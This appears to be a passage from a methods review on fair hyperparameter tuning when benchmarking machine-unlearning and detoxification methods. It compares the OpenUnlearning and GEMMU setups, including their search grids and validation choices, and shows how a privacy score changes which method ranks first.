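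Both the default and the tuned configuration need to be tested on fresh prompts, or luck will inflate the tuned one's score. When Zhang and colleagues used random search to find mathematics prompts, the winner's score on the questions used to pick it correctly indicated whether tuning beat the default in only 21 of 44 cases. This was a harsh test because their reference picks almost at random from the shortlist, but the errors favored tuning, as expected.

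### Shared codebases and benchmarks

Shared software makes much of the protocol easier, and the closest examples come from unlearning. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines nine unlearning methods, 16 evaluation measures and three existing benchmarks in one codebase. Before this, the same method could differ between benchmarks. For example, two of them used different formulations of NPO. Chew and colleagues' benchmark, GEMMU, tests whether models can forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits.

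| | Dorna and colleagues | Chew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the comparison | Llama-3.2-1B | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Methods compared | 8 | 9 |
| Same for all methods | batch size 32, optimizer | batch size 2, 8 epochs, LoRA with rank 16 |
| Search for each method | 20 to 27 configurations | 4 learning rates, plus 3 values of one other setting for some methods |
| Basis for choosing settings | forgetting and general ability | forgetting and retention on the training examples |

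Chew and colleagues built GEMMU partly because five of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed gave every method the same settings. Their comparison of KL Min and RMU on LLaVA shows that the choice of a shared learning rate can change which method looks better. RMU was clearly better at $10^{-5}$, where KL Min had almost no effect, but KL Min was better by a wide margin at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

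Neither comparison follows the full protocol. Dorna and colleagues say that each method had 27 trials, but their published grids contain 20 configurations for two methods and 24 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that ranked first. That difference is minor, but the learning-rate ranges were less even. They covered a 30-fold range for UNDIAL, which trains the model on a corrected version of its own predictions, and a fivefold range for the other methods. Chew and colleagues used one seed and had no separate validation set because they had only five training images per concept. Choosing settings on the training examples can favor methods that memorize them, and Chew and colleagues recommend a validation set for benchmarks with more data.

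Both projects also leave a larger choice to the user: how to combine several scores into one ranking. Dorna and colleagues ranked methods by forgetting, general ability and privacy, where the privacy score measures how closely a model resembles one that never saw the unwanted data. SimNPO came first with 0.53 out of 1. GradDiff, which raises the loss on unwanted text and lowers it on text to be kept, came last with 0.009. Without the privacy score, the same GradDiff model came first with 0.87, and SimNPO would be sixth by the published component scores. GEMMU, which has no privacy score, ranks a method of the same kind as GradDiff first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3.

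The rule for choosing settings probably contributed to GradDiff's last place. Dorna and colleagues tuned every method for forgetting and general ability but not for privacy, because measuring privacy requires a model trained without the unwanted data, which a real user would not have. The search could therefore favor GradDiff settings that removed too much, which lowered the method's final rank because the ranking included privacy. A detoxification study would have the same problem if it tuned methods for toxicity and perplexity but ranked them partly on how well they handle dialects.

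Neither project includes a test of toxic text generation. OpenUnlearning would be a reasonable starting point because it already contains NPO and RMU, two of the baselines in the REPO paper. Researchers would have to add the toxicity pairs, the prompts, a classifier with a fixed version and the missing methods. Each addition needs Python code and a configuration file. The configuration files list each run's settings, so publishing them with the validation scores would give readers most of the record they need.
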